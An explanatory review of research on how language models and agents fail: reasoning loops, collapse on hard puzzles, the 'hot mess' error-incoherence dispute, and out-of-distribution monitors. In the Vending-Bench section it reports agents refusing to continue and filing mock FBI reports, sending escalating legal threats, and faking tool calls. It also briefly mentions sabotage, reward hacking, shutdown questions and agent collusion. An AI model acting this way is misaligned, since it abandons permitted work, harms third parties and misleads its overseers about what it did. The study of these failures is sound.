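Developers usually recommend running reasoning models at a fairly high temperature to avoid loops, and all nine models looped less as the temperature rose. But in the proof example, the student still picks the right step only 8% of the time at a temperature of 1, compared with 80% for the teacher. If every other choice leads back to the same point, the student needs 12.5 attempts on average and the teacher 1.25. Raising the temperature further can't bring the student's chance of picking the right step above 1 in 11, because it gives all ten forward steps the same probability.

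The graph task gave similar results. Pipis and colleagues used a version in which the training walks sometimes explored wrong paths, so that a network could recover from a bad choice. At a temperature of 1, the loops mostly disappeared, but the network still made the error that had caused them. Its walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. It reached the goal in about 72% of tests, while a perfect learner with the same length limit would almost always reach it.

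They also sampled 50 continuations of the problem about sorted pairs from each model and had GPT-5 check whether each one contained a key insight. At a temperature of 0.7, 1 of the student's continuations did, compared with 34 of the teacher's. At a temperature of 1, the student's count rose to 8, still far below the teacher's 32.

Raising the temperature worked much better for the correlated errors. The network's probabilities were already close to 20% for each path, so sampling from them came close to the ideal behaviour. Accuracy rose to about 99%, and the walks were as long as a perfect learner's. So how much a higher temperature hides the errors depends on how wrong the probabilities are.

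Sampling doesn't always prevent loops in real models. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) counts an attempt as looping if the model repeatedly resumes from a point it has already found to be wrong. A substantial share of failed attempts at AIME 2025 problems looped, with both sampling and greedy decoding.

### Two kinds of loop

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) collected 700 problems of types that tend to cause loops, including long division and logical paradoxes. They distinguished numerical loops, in which digits repeat, from statement loops, in which sentences repeat. Numerical loops occurred in every kind of model. Statement loops were common in many reasoning models, reaching 45% in one, but stayed below 3% in models without reasoning training.

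Commercial models looped less often, at 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on. Neither looped on AIME 2025, so the rates on these specially chosen problems overstate how often users would see a loop.

Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, while Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less. The difference may come from combining statement loops with numerical loops. From Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B, statement loops fell from 10.4% to 4.3%, but numerical loops rose from 18.9% to 26.4%. Larger models may be better at getting past a difficult step but no better at writing out hundreds of digits.

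Statement loops usually began when a model had reached an impasse. It started more and more sentences with words like "But" and "Wait", and its sentences repeated the same ideas before they repeated the same words. The entropy of its predictions was unusually high when the loop began, then dropped almost to zero.

Models can also loop more often when asked for structured output than for prose. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (2026), Qwen3-4B never looped when the prompt called for prose, but looped in 21% of cases when it called for structured output. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 7% and 16%. A standard penalty on repeated text lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks by up to 14.2 points.

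### Shorter reasoning on harder puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle whose difficulty could be increased step by step. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the shortest solution. Each model gave 25 answers for each puzzle size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 had limits of 64,000 tokens.

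Every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some puzzle size. The models reasoned more as the puzzles grew, but near the point of collapse they began to reason less, even though they were mostly far below their limits. This decline in reasoning was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

When Shojaee and colleagues included an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks as without it, so the collapse doesn't seem to come from not knowing the method.

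### Output limits and impossible puzzles

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, objects that the experiments confused being unable to solve a puzzle with being unwilling to write out a long answer. At about 10 tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the 12-disk solution (about 41,000 tokens) but not the 13-disk one (about 82,000). However, most models collapsed before nine disks, which need only about 5,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models cut their answers short anyway. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

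Longer answers also have more chances for error. If each token is right 99.9% of the time, a five-disk solution of 310 tokens is entirely right about 73% of the time, and an eight-disk solution of 2,550 tokens about 8% of the time. Accuracy could therefore collapse without any change in how the model reasons. But with a constant error rate, the first mistake should come at about the same move whatever the number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks and only after move 100 with 10, so a constant error rate can't fully explain the collapse. Nor would it explain why the reasoning became shorter.

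Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle and reports very high accuracy, though from few trials. This is good evidence that the models knew the algorithm, but weaker evidence that they could have carried it out, since the program is short and common in textbooks.

The most damaging objection concerns River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents must cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues tested such cases and counted them as failures, even though a model is right to give up on an impossible puzzle. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, a version that can be solved in 11 moves.

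In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) addressed both objections using Gemini 2.5 Pro. They split the Tower of Hanoi into a series of requests, each for only a few moves from the current position. The model still failed at around eight disks, so the length of the answer wasn't the main problem. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reached the same conclusion with a limit of 30,000 tokens, which no answer exceeded.

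On solvable versions of River Crossing, Gemini did far better than the original results suggested. It reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which takes up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work. A long solution therefore does not by itself cause failure, at least when each step is easy to find.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also found the decline in reasoning when they retested it. They measured tokens per request, because a run that fails on its first request ends early, which makes total tokens misleading. They report that tokens per request also rose with difficulty and then fell once the puzzle was too hard. They suggest that the model implicitly recognises that it can't solve the puzzle, but a model could also write less because it quickly settles on a wrong answer, without registering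 that the puzzle is too hard.

The researchers also had two copies of the model take turns at the same puzzle. This version performed worse, but it kept using many tokens, moving disks back and forth without breaking the rules. So the same model could stop early or loop on the same puzzle, depending on the setup.

### Do newer models give up?

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine kinds of puzzle and found that two newer models, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve larger puzzles than Claude 3.7 Sonnet before collapsing, but still collapsed on most kinds.

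Newer models also reason less on problems beyond them in some comparisons, but not in others. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) sorted maths problems into four levels of difficulty. In failed attempts, average output fell from 101,700 tokens at the easiest level to 73,900 at the hardest for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 31,300 to 19,900 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to the study, the simplest reading is that models abandon lines of reasoning sooner on hard problems. But when all attempts were counted, Kimi K2.6 wrote slightly more on the hardest problems than on the easiest.

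Other studies found that failed attempts are usually longer than successful ones. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), GPT-5 used 86% more tokens when it was wrong than when it was right, and only two of 25 models used fewer when wrong. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 typically used four to six times as many reasoning tokens on items it failed.

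These results are compatible if reasoning length rises and then falls with difficulty. Successes are mostly on easier problems, where answers are short. Failures are longest near the limit of a model's ability and somewhat shorter far beyond it. If so, a short failed attempt would suggest either that the problem was far too hard or that the model made a quick mistake on an easy one.

### Simpler in different ways

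A loop, like the list that repeats "red", has a short description but still depends on the input. It also takes a lot of computation, since it may run until the model reaches its output limit.

Whether stopping early or looping counts as simpler depends on whether simplicity means less computation or a shorter description. Stopping early uses less computation than the behaviour it replaces, and looping uses more. Looping clearly has a shorter description, but an attempt that stops early is simpler only in being shorter. When Gemini 3.1 Pro writes 20,000 tokens of failed mathematics instead of 31,000, the shorter attempt may use equally sophisticated methods and depend just as much on the problem.

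### Agents that lose the thread

An agent is a language model that acts repeatedly through tools, such as email. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave agents $500 and a simulated vending machine to run. The agents ordered goods, set prices and paid a daily fee of $2. Each task was easy, but a run could last 2,000 messages. The table shows results for one person and for some of the models, which had five runs each.

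| | Average final worth | Worst run | How far into the run sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 13% |

Every model had runs that went badly wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made money in three of its five runs and o3-mini in four. Gemini 1.5 Flash had one successful run, and the other four failed within days without making a sale.

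The failures often began with the same small mistake. The agent received an expected delivery date, tried to stock the machine on the morning of that date, and got an error because the goods hadn't arrived yet. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agents took very different courses:

- Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that the business had closed, reported the daily fee to the FBI as a crime, and refused to continue.
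- o3-mini later began to describe its tool calls in words instead of making them, and did so for about 1,300 messages.
- Claude 3.5 Haiku emailed a supplier every day with growing legal threats, eventually giving one second's notice.

Only o3-mini's failure was close to plain repetition. Haiku's demands became more elaborate, and Sonnet wrote mock crime reports, so it is hard to call their failures simpler than ordering more drinks. Recovery was rare, but after hundreds of unproductive messages, Gemini 2.0 Flash reread an old email, noticed its date and resumed selling.

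Backlund and Petersson argue that full memory doesn't explain the failures. Across nine models, the day sales stopped correlated only weakly (0.167) with the day the agent's 30,000-token memory filled up, but the correlation rises to about 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro. The higher figure could arise even if full memory doesn't cause the failures, because some agents get through more simulated days per message, which would delay both events. Stronger evidence for their claim is that Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, and that GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one.

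Run length may matter mainly because it gives an agent more opportunities to go wrong. If the chance of derailing is 1% per day and recovery is rare, about 63% of runs will have derailed by day 100, even if the agent is as reliable on the last day as on the first. If reliability itself declined, runs that had survived for 50 days would become more likely to fail on each later day. Five runs per model are too few to test this.

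### Agents in 2026

Later agents can keep a business going for much longer. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a successor test that lasts a simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) covers a competitive version, in which Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. An agent that stopped selling in the first few weeks could hardly have earned that much.

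However, an average can hide failed runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average in the original test even though it sold nothing in one of its five runs. *AutoVend* (2026), another vending benchmark, notes that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail. One would need the results of individual runs to know whether derailments have become rare or only less costly.

Loops also persist in agents. *CLASHarness* (2026) tested ten commercial models on computer tasks with a limit of 20 steps. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high improved five of them and made no significant difference to four. The success rate of the tenth, Gemini 3.5 Flash, fell from 13.5% to 3.0%. Repetitive reasoning used up its steps, and the model hit the limit in 91.9% of its failed rounds.

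## Consistent errors and scattered errors

The agents in Vending-Bench could do well on one run and fail on the next run of the same task. To describe how a model fails, we also need to know whether it fails the same way on repeated runs.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) argues that models fail less consistently as tasks require longer reasoning. It builds on a 2023 blog post in which co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein suggested that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. The paper's argument competes with the idea that failures become simpler, since a model that fell back on one fixed answer would fail very consistently.

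Scattered failures can still be simple in one sense. A model that answers multiple-choice questions by picking a letter at random gives inconsistent answers, but its behaviour doesn't depend on the input.

### Bias and variance

Suppose we ask a model the same question many times. Let y be the right answer, f the model's answer on one attempt, and f̄ its average answer, all written as lists of numbers. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

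average of ‖y − f‖² = ‖y − f̄‖² + average of ‖f − f̄‖²

The first part, squared bias, measures how wrong the model is on average. The second, variance, measures how much its attempts differ from each other. Statisticians usually apply this formula to many models trained separately on the same kind of data. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one trained model fixed and vary the solved examples in its prompt and the random sampling of its output.

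Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ error

where the sums run over all the questions. It is 0 if the model gives the same answer to a question every time, and it approaches 1 if the attempts are right on average but individually wrong.

When there are only two possible answers, error-incoherence is the chance that a model that got a question wrong would get it right on a second try. For example, suppose two models each score 80% on a test of 100 yes-or-no questions. One is always right on 80 questions and always wrong on the other 20, so its error-incoherence is 0. The other is right on 80% of its attempts at every question, so its error-incoherence is 0.8. Running each question several times and taking the majority answer would greatly improve the second model's score but leave the first model's unchanged.

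### The same ignorance in different formats

When a question has more than two options, the measure also depends on how a model expresses its answer. For a question with four options, the right answer might be (1, 0, 0, 0).

| Behaviour | Squared bias | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the same wrong option | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Choosing an option at random | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
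| Reporting 25% for each option every time | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The random guesser and the model that reports 25% are equally uninformative. But the guesser has an error-incoherence of 0.5, while the other model scores 0, the same as a model with a fixed misconception. A classifier that has reverted to a constant prediction would therefore count as perfectly coherent if we scored its probabilities, but not if we sampled answers from them.

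For their main results on multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues asked the commercial models for a probability for each option, so that the models could express uncertainty. They also tested the usual format, in which the model picks one option, and found similar trends. This suggests that the format mainly affects how high error-incoherence is, not whether it rises or falls.

Error-incoherence also depends on the error measure. Their main results use cross-entropy instead of squared error, with a corresponding split into bias and variance. Cross-entropy is infinite when a model gives the right answer a probability of zero, so they add 10⁻¹² to every probability. Under this measure, the random guesser's error-incoherence is about 0.93 instead of 0.5. Adding 10⁻⁶ would make it about 0.87. The trends were again similar under both measures, but a statement such as "93% of the error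 is incoherent" means little unless the reader knows the error measure and the constant added.

### The tests

The main experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models, all from 2025. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. On the multiple-choice tests, each model made three attempts per question with each of ten sets of solved examples.

- GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge) are multiple-choice exams.
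- In SWE-bench, an agent fixes real software problems. Hägele and colleagues recorded which unit tests (small automatic checks) its code passed, so the error is the share of tests that failed.
- The safety questions ask a model about matters such as being shut down or having its goals changed. They used both multiple-choice and open-ended versions.
- In the synthetic task, they trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface.

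Open-ended answers have no agreed target, so the researchers couldn't measure bias. Instead, they converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how much the lists varied. This variation is weaker evidence about errors, since two acceptable answers can differ and a change of wording may add some variance.

### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

For each model, Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by average reasoning length and divided them into equal groups. Error-incoherence was higher in the groups with longer reasoning. On SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions the agent took. The increase was steeper for some models than for others. On short SWE-bench tasks, o3-mini had the most consistent errors of any model, but its error-incoherence rose fastest. On GPQA, the Qwen3 models all had nearly the same error-incoherence at a given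 reasoning length, even though the larger ones were more accurate.

The results on the multiple-choice safety questions are less complete. They varied between question sets, some were noisy, and the appendix leaves out sets without a noticeable trend. Hägele and colleagues give the example of a question about being disconnected, where Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on nearly every attempt, but they chose it because its variance was among the highest in the dataset.

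Questions with long reasoning also tend to be harder, and one commenter argued that this makes the result trivial, because harder tasks bring more mistakes and mistakes are variance. But mistakes can be consistent. A student who believes that heavy objects fall faster will get the same physics questions wrong every time. Harder questions could have exposed more misconceptions of this kind, which would have made the errors more consistent.

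Hägele and colleagues separated length from difficulty by comparing attempts at the same question. They split each question's attempts at the median reasoning length. The two groups had similar accuracy, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer group. They found the same pattern on SWE-bench when they split the runs by number of actions.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. A short chain of reasoning might support only one or two of the options, while a long chain might support any of them. If so, the scatter comes from the questions and would appear whichever model answered them. This explanation fits the data well, because when a model has to pick one option and is right equally often in both groups on each question, higher error-incoherence can only mean that its wrong answers are spread over more options. The critique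 therefore weakens the hot mess paper's claim to have found something about models. It matters less to someone who only wants to predict whether errors after long reasoning will be consistent.

When Hägele and colleagues gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning caused the scatter, error-incoherence should have risen. More likely, some attempts run long because the model has found no convincing answer, and these attempts then end in different places.

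### Averaging the attempts

Combining several attempts reduces scatter. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, variance was inversely proportional to group size, while squared bias stayed the same.

For the random guesser in the table, averaging 32 guesses would reduce the variance from 0.75 to about 0.02 and the error-incoherence from 50% to 3%. The average would be close to 25% for each option, which is nearly the same output as the model that assigns 25% to every option. Averaging would make the errors more consistent and reduce the total error by almost half, but the combined answer still wouldn't identify the right option.

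Agents often can't use this remedy, because an action such as emailing a supplier can't be repeated 32 times and averaged the way answers to an exam question can.

### Larger models

The effect of model size is much less clear. Hägele and colleagues grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, then compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. On the easiest questions, larger models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed constant or increased with size, a trend they describe as noisy. Accuracy improved with size in every group.

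A larger model can have higher error-incoherence even when its answers are less scattered. Suppose a larger model reduces squared bias from 0.4 to 0.1 and variance from 0.4 to 0.2. Its total error falls from 0.8 to 0.3, but its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 67% because bias falls faster than variance. On the hardest questions, Qwen3's squared bias and variance both fell with size, but variance fell more slowly.

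Rising error-incoherence can be a sign of learning. Suppose a small model always gives the same wrong answer to a two-option question, while a larger one gets it right half the time. Error-incoherence is 0% for the small model and 50% for the larger one, because the larger one has started to answer correctly.

Other model families gave mixed results. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence tended to rise with size for Gemma 3, but Llama 3 was an exception on MMLU. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, points out that Gemma 3's errors became more consistent with size on four of the five groups of questions. He considers the upward slopes for Qwen3 to be noise. The paper's summary is that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings", which he calls selective.

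Replying to RobertM, one of the researchers defended the summary by pointing to two other settings where the relationship was clear. One is a survey from the 2023 blog post, in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent. But the people ranking coherence judged how well each entity's behaviour fits a single set of goals, which is different from whether a model repeats its mistakes.

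The other setting is the synthetic task, where the models had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. Larger models ended closer to the lowest point of the surface, and their squared bias fell faster than their variance. However, this experiment used greedy decoding, so a given model always ends in the same place from a given starting point. The variance must come from using different starting points, whereas on the exams it came from repeating the same question.

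Neither setting provides much evidence about how large language models change with size. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent", which is a fairer summary. They call the effect of longer reasoning and action their most robust finding.

### Why would errors scatter?

Hägele and colleagues suggest that random errors build up over a long sequence of steps unless something corrects them, but they don't test this or any other mechanism. It can't be the whole explanation, because consistent errors also build up, and they do so faster.

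Suppose an agent tries to walk in a straight line, but each step moves it sideways by a random amount with an average of 0.1 and a variance of 1. After n steps, the variance is n and the squared bias is (0.1n)². The error-incoherence is therefore 1/(1 + 0.01n), which is about 91% after 10 steps, 50% after 100 and 9% after 1,000. In this example, longer tasks make failures more consistent, even though random errors keep accumulating.

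The opposite result occurs only if something limits consistent errors more than random ones. For example, training might remove a steady drift because the drift appears in every attempt. Small differences between attempts might also grow, as when two attempts at a proof use different methods and never converge.

*The Hot Mess of AI* also argues that systems which reliably optimise one fixed goal are extremely rare among all possible dynamical systems (systems whose state changes step by step according to a rule), so we shouldn't expect a language model to become one without considerable effort. RobertM quotes Claude Opus 4.5's reply that systems that produce grammatical English are equally rare, yet training produces them. The researcher who answered RobertM agreed, and said the point was only that any such property takes work. But developers are putting a lot of work into making models pursue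 long tasks reliably, so we can infer little from the argument about how future models will fail.

*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that much of the scatter comes from agents losing track of information given early in a task. It distinguishes these agents from those that never look for the information they need, and from those that have the information but act badly because their values are wrong. One could identify the cause by rerunning failed tasks with the important information repeated just before the decision, or by giving the agent an explicit way to ask for more. Failures that remained would point to the agent's values. The post reports no results from such tests.

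### What scattered errors say about goals

Hägele and colleagues asked whether advanced AI is more likely to cause harm by competently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They associate the first with bias and the second with variance, and conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

RobertM's main objection is that a share of the error doesn't measure the error's size or the model's capability. He imagines a system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, so that nearly all of its error is "incoherent", and asks why that should reassure anyone. A broken program that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. The researcher who replied agreed about the broken program, but said that the first system would still be in a better position because any unintended goal it pursued would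 be less likely to be the same across copies or over time.

The reply is reasonable for harms that need many copies of a model to work towards the same end, but weaker for harms that need only one attempt. Variation between attempts doesn't show that any single attempt was confused. If a model sabotages a task once in 1,000 attempts, its error-incoherence on that task is 99.9%, but the one act of sabotage could be carefully planned.

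Bias doesn't imply a wrong goal either. RobertM notes that a lack of ability can also cause consistent errors. The smaller models in the synthetic task consistently missed the target because they couldn't follow the path, not because they were misaligned. On GPQA, a consistent error is more likely to come from a false belief about chemistry than from a hidden aim. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin is a better example of what Hägele and colleagues have in mind, since it was skilled and failed in much the same way each time.

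The tests also gave models little opportunity to learn a wrong goal from a badly chosen reward. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what its designers wanted. They believe the second was negligible in their tasks but worry that it would dominate in capable models trained on a poorly specified objective. They therefore conclude that research on reward hacking (earning reward in ways the designers didn't intend) becomes relatively more important.

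Another commenter pointed out that random behaviour can be optimal. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy against a good opponent is to choose each move at random. A perfect player would therefore score as highly variable on a measure based on moves, but might not on one based on long-run results.

Part of the dispute came from the word "incoherence", which suggests muddled thinking. In another reply, a member of the team said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would describe what they study more precisely, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment. The current version of the paper uses "error-incoherence". The experiments weren't designed to answer whether an evaluator can treat consistent failure as evidence of intent.

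### Long reasoning and unfamiliar inputs

None of these experiments measured how unfamiliar the questions were. Reasoning length is a rough guide to what models find difficult, and different models' reasoning lengths on GPQA were correlated. But difficult questions aren't always unfamiliar. A long calculation of a type the model has seen many times may still take thousands of tokens.

A model that lacks knowledge can make scattered errors even without long reasoning, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one birthday. It can also be completely consistent, by answering "I don't know" every time. If we counted those abstentions as errors and scored them all alike, the model's error-incoherence by the squared-error measure would be 0, however little it knew.

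One could test the effect of unfamiliarity directly by writing pairs of questions that need equally long reasoning but differ in how familiar their content is, such as the same calculation in common units and in invented ones. If error-incoherence were higher on the unfamiliar version, the hot mess idea would apply to unfamiliar inputs as well as long tasks. If the models kept making the same mistake, such as using the familiar conversion factor, that would be better evidence of a fallback.

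### Locking in and staying unsure

Another approach is to look for signs of failure within a single attempt. *How Language Models Fail* (Thoria, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes committed failure, in which a model settles early on a wrong path, from persistent uncertainty, in which it never settles on any path.

They tested models including Qwen3.5, Gemma 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro on maths, science and coding problems. For each token the model wrote, they calculated five signals from its probabilities:

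- the entropy;
- the gap between the two most probable tokens;
- the negative logarithm of the top probability;
- the number of tokens needed to reach a combined probability of 90%;
- the share of the listed tokens that were nearly as probable as the top one.

They took the average and the maximum of each signal over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, and trained a simple classifier on these ten numbers to predict whether the final answer would be wrong. They then did the same with the full text, and compared the classifiers by PR-AUC, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about equal to the failure rate for random ones. Failing models often write more after giving their answer, so in the main analysis they removed any text after the answer.

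Thoria and colleagues call a failure committed if an early part of the text predicts it better than the whole text does, and they call the early window that predicts it best the "commitment point". If the full text always predicts best, they call the failure persistent uncertainty. The clearest committed case was Gemma 4 31B on coding problems, where the score for predicting failure was 0.43 with the first 256 tokens and 0.37 with the full text. They classify Llama 3.1 8B on competition maths as persistent uncertainty because the score rose from about 0.76 with the first 128 tokens to 0.82 with the full text.

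Thoria and colleagues report 14 committed and 9 persistent cases among 23 combinations of model and dataset, and say that their predictions held in 20 of the 23. These results aren't an independent test of the predictions, because the researchers also used the results to classify the cases. A case counts as committed only if an early window did better than the full text, so the prediction that early windows do better in committed cases has to hold in all 14. They predicted that the full text would do better in the persistent cases, and it did in 6 of the 9. The 23 also count Gemma on one maths dataset four times, once for each band of difficulty. Counting it once gives 17 of 20.

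The effect is also small. The best early window improved the score by an average of 0.013 over the committed cases, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.005 to 0.020. Choosing the best of several windows makes some improvement likely even if all the windows are equally good. A fairer test would choose the window using half the questions and measure the improvement on the other half.

The margin between the classes is also small. GPT-4o on GPQA counts as committed with an improvement of 0.005. The largest Qwen3.5 model on coding problems counts as persistent, although the printed results show an improvement of about 0.015 for its first 128 tokens. The rule also considers statistical reliability, which probably explains the difference. A case can therefore count as persistent because the evidence for commitment is weak.

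Even a large improvement wouldn't show that the model had committed to one line of reasoning. The first few hundred tokens often restate the problem and set up a method, and a model may be less certain there when a problem is hard. Later tokens, such as routine algebra, could dilute that signal whether or not the model could still switch to another line of reasoning. Sampling many continuations from the supposed commitment point could test this. If the model had committed, nearly all of them should reach the same wrong answer.

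Thoria and colleagues collected 15 answers per question from three models on GPQA and found that agreement between attempts predicted failure much better than the token signals did, with scores of about 0.78 and 0.42. They expect committed models to repeat the same wrong answer across attempts, which would make agreement a poor warning sign, but the result held for the committed model (Gemma) as well as the two persistent ones. Adding the token signals to agreement improved the score by 0.026 to 0.045, but with only 198 questions, the confidence intervals for the individual improvements included zero.

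This result makes more sense if we separate commitment within an attempt from consistency between attempts. A model could choose one of four wrong methods in its first sentence, never reconsider it, and choose a different one next time, so its errors would be scattered despite its early commitment. Another model could hesitate throughout every attempt and still always end with the same wrong answer. We therefore can't use early commitment to measure bias or hesitation to measure variance. The 15 answers per question would be enough to roughly estimate error-incoherence in all three models, which would show whether commitment and consistency are related in practice.

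## Signals that an input is unfamiliar

Thoria and colleagues looked for signs of failure in text as a model was writing it. A monitor can also examine the input and the network's response to it, and raise an alarm before anyone knows whether the answer is right. Most monitors compute a number for each input or batch and raise an alarm when it crosses a threshold.

### Different, wrong or harmful

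An alarm could mean that an input differs from the training data, that the model is wrong about that input, or that a change in the inputs is lowering the model's accuracy. People often confuse these meanings.

Suppose a cat-dog classifier correctly labels 72 of 80 photographs and 18 of 20 pencil sketches. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs flags all 20 sketches, but only 2 of them are among the classifier's 10 errors. A perfect detector of errors flags the 8 photographs and 2 sketches that the classifier got wrong. A perfect detector of harmful shifts flags nothing, because the classifier is 90% accurate on both kinds of picture.

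The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar input higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. A detector no better than chance gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Researchers also use AUROC to measure how well a score separates wrong answers from right ones.

A model gets some familiar inputs wrong, so a single AUROC can mix how well a detector identifies unfamiliar inputs with how well it identifies likely errors. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) therefore also compares unfamiliar images separately with familiar images the model classifies correctly and with those it misclassifies. A detector that only responds to likely errors would do well on the first comparison and badly on the second.

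A detector with a high AUROC can still be wrong about most of the inputs it flags. If 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest, only about 16% of the flagged inputs are unfamiliar.

### Confidence and the size of the features

The simplest signal is the maximum softmax probability, the probability that a classifier gives to its top class. It works to the extent that networks are less confident about unfamiliar inputs. Hein and colleagues' classifiers, for example, were less confident on image datasets other than the ones they were trained on.

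It fails when confidence grows far from the training data, or when a network reverts to label frequencies that heavily favour one class.

Softmax also discards the overall size of the logits, so logits of 4 and 1 give the same probabilities as 14 and 11. The energy score, which *SABRE* (2026) describes as the "log-sum-exp of the logits", is about 4.05 in the first case and 14.05 in the second. If unfamiliar inputs produce smaller logits, a low energy score can signal an unfamiliar input even when the softmax probability is high.

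A small feature norm can also be a sign that an input is unfamiliar. The feature norm is the length of the vector that a layer uses to represent the input, and for unfamiliar inputs this vector often shrinks from layer to layer.

But in Kang and colleagues' experiments, adversarial digits and faces with impulse noise produced longer feature vectors than the originals. A monitor that relied only on short feature vectors to detect unfamiliar inputs would have rated these as more familiar than ordinary ones.

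### Distance to familiar examples

Another approach measures how far a new input's features lie from those of the training examples. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the input is from the centre of a class, relative to how much the class varies in that direction. If the features typically vary by 10 units in one direction and 1 unit in another, an input 5 units from the centre is ordinary in the first direction and very unusual in the second. Nearest-neighbour methods measure the distance to the closest stored training examples, without assuming that a class has any particular shape.

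Both methods fail when the network gives an unfamiliar input almost the same features as a familiar one. For example, a network trained to tell cats from dogs might do this with an airplane.

The length of a feature vector can be a useful signal for one detector but noise for another. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared the ordinary Mahalanobis distance with a version that normalises the features first. The normalised version did better in 93% of comparisons on a convolutional network and 61% on a vision transformer.

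### Disagreement between models

Models that fit the same training data can still differ elsewhere, so disagreement can be a sign that the data didn't settle the answer.

This fails when the models share a mistake, such as recognising cows by the grass.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods of predicting a model's accuracy on shifted data without labels, using 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. For most datasets, it ranked a set of models by predicted accuracy and compared this with their ranking by true accuracy. The method based on agreement between models had a rank correlation of 0.991 on CIFAR-10-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, the correlation was −0.637, so the models it ranked higher tended to be less accurate.

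All ten methods had trouble when a shift broke a misleading correlation. In the CelebA dataset of faces, for instance, most blond people in the training data are women, and models learn to confidently classify blond men as not blond. None of the methods reached a correlation of 0.7 on CelebA. Yu and colleagues tested five of the methods on shifts without a strong misleading correlation, and the failure disappeared.

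### Stability under small changes

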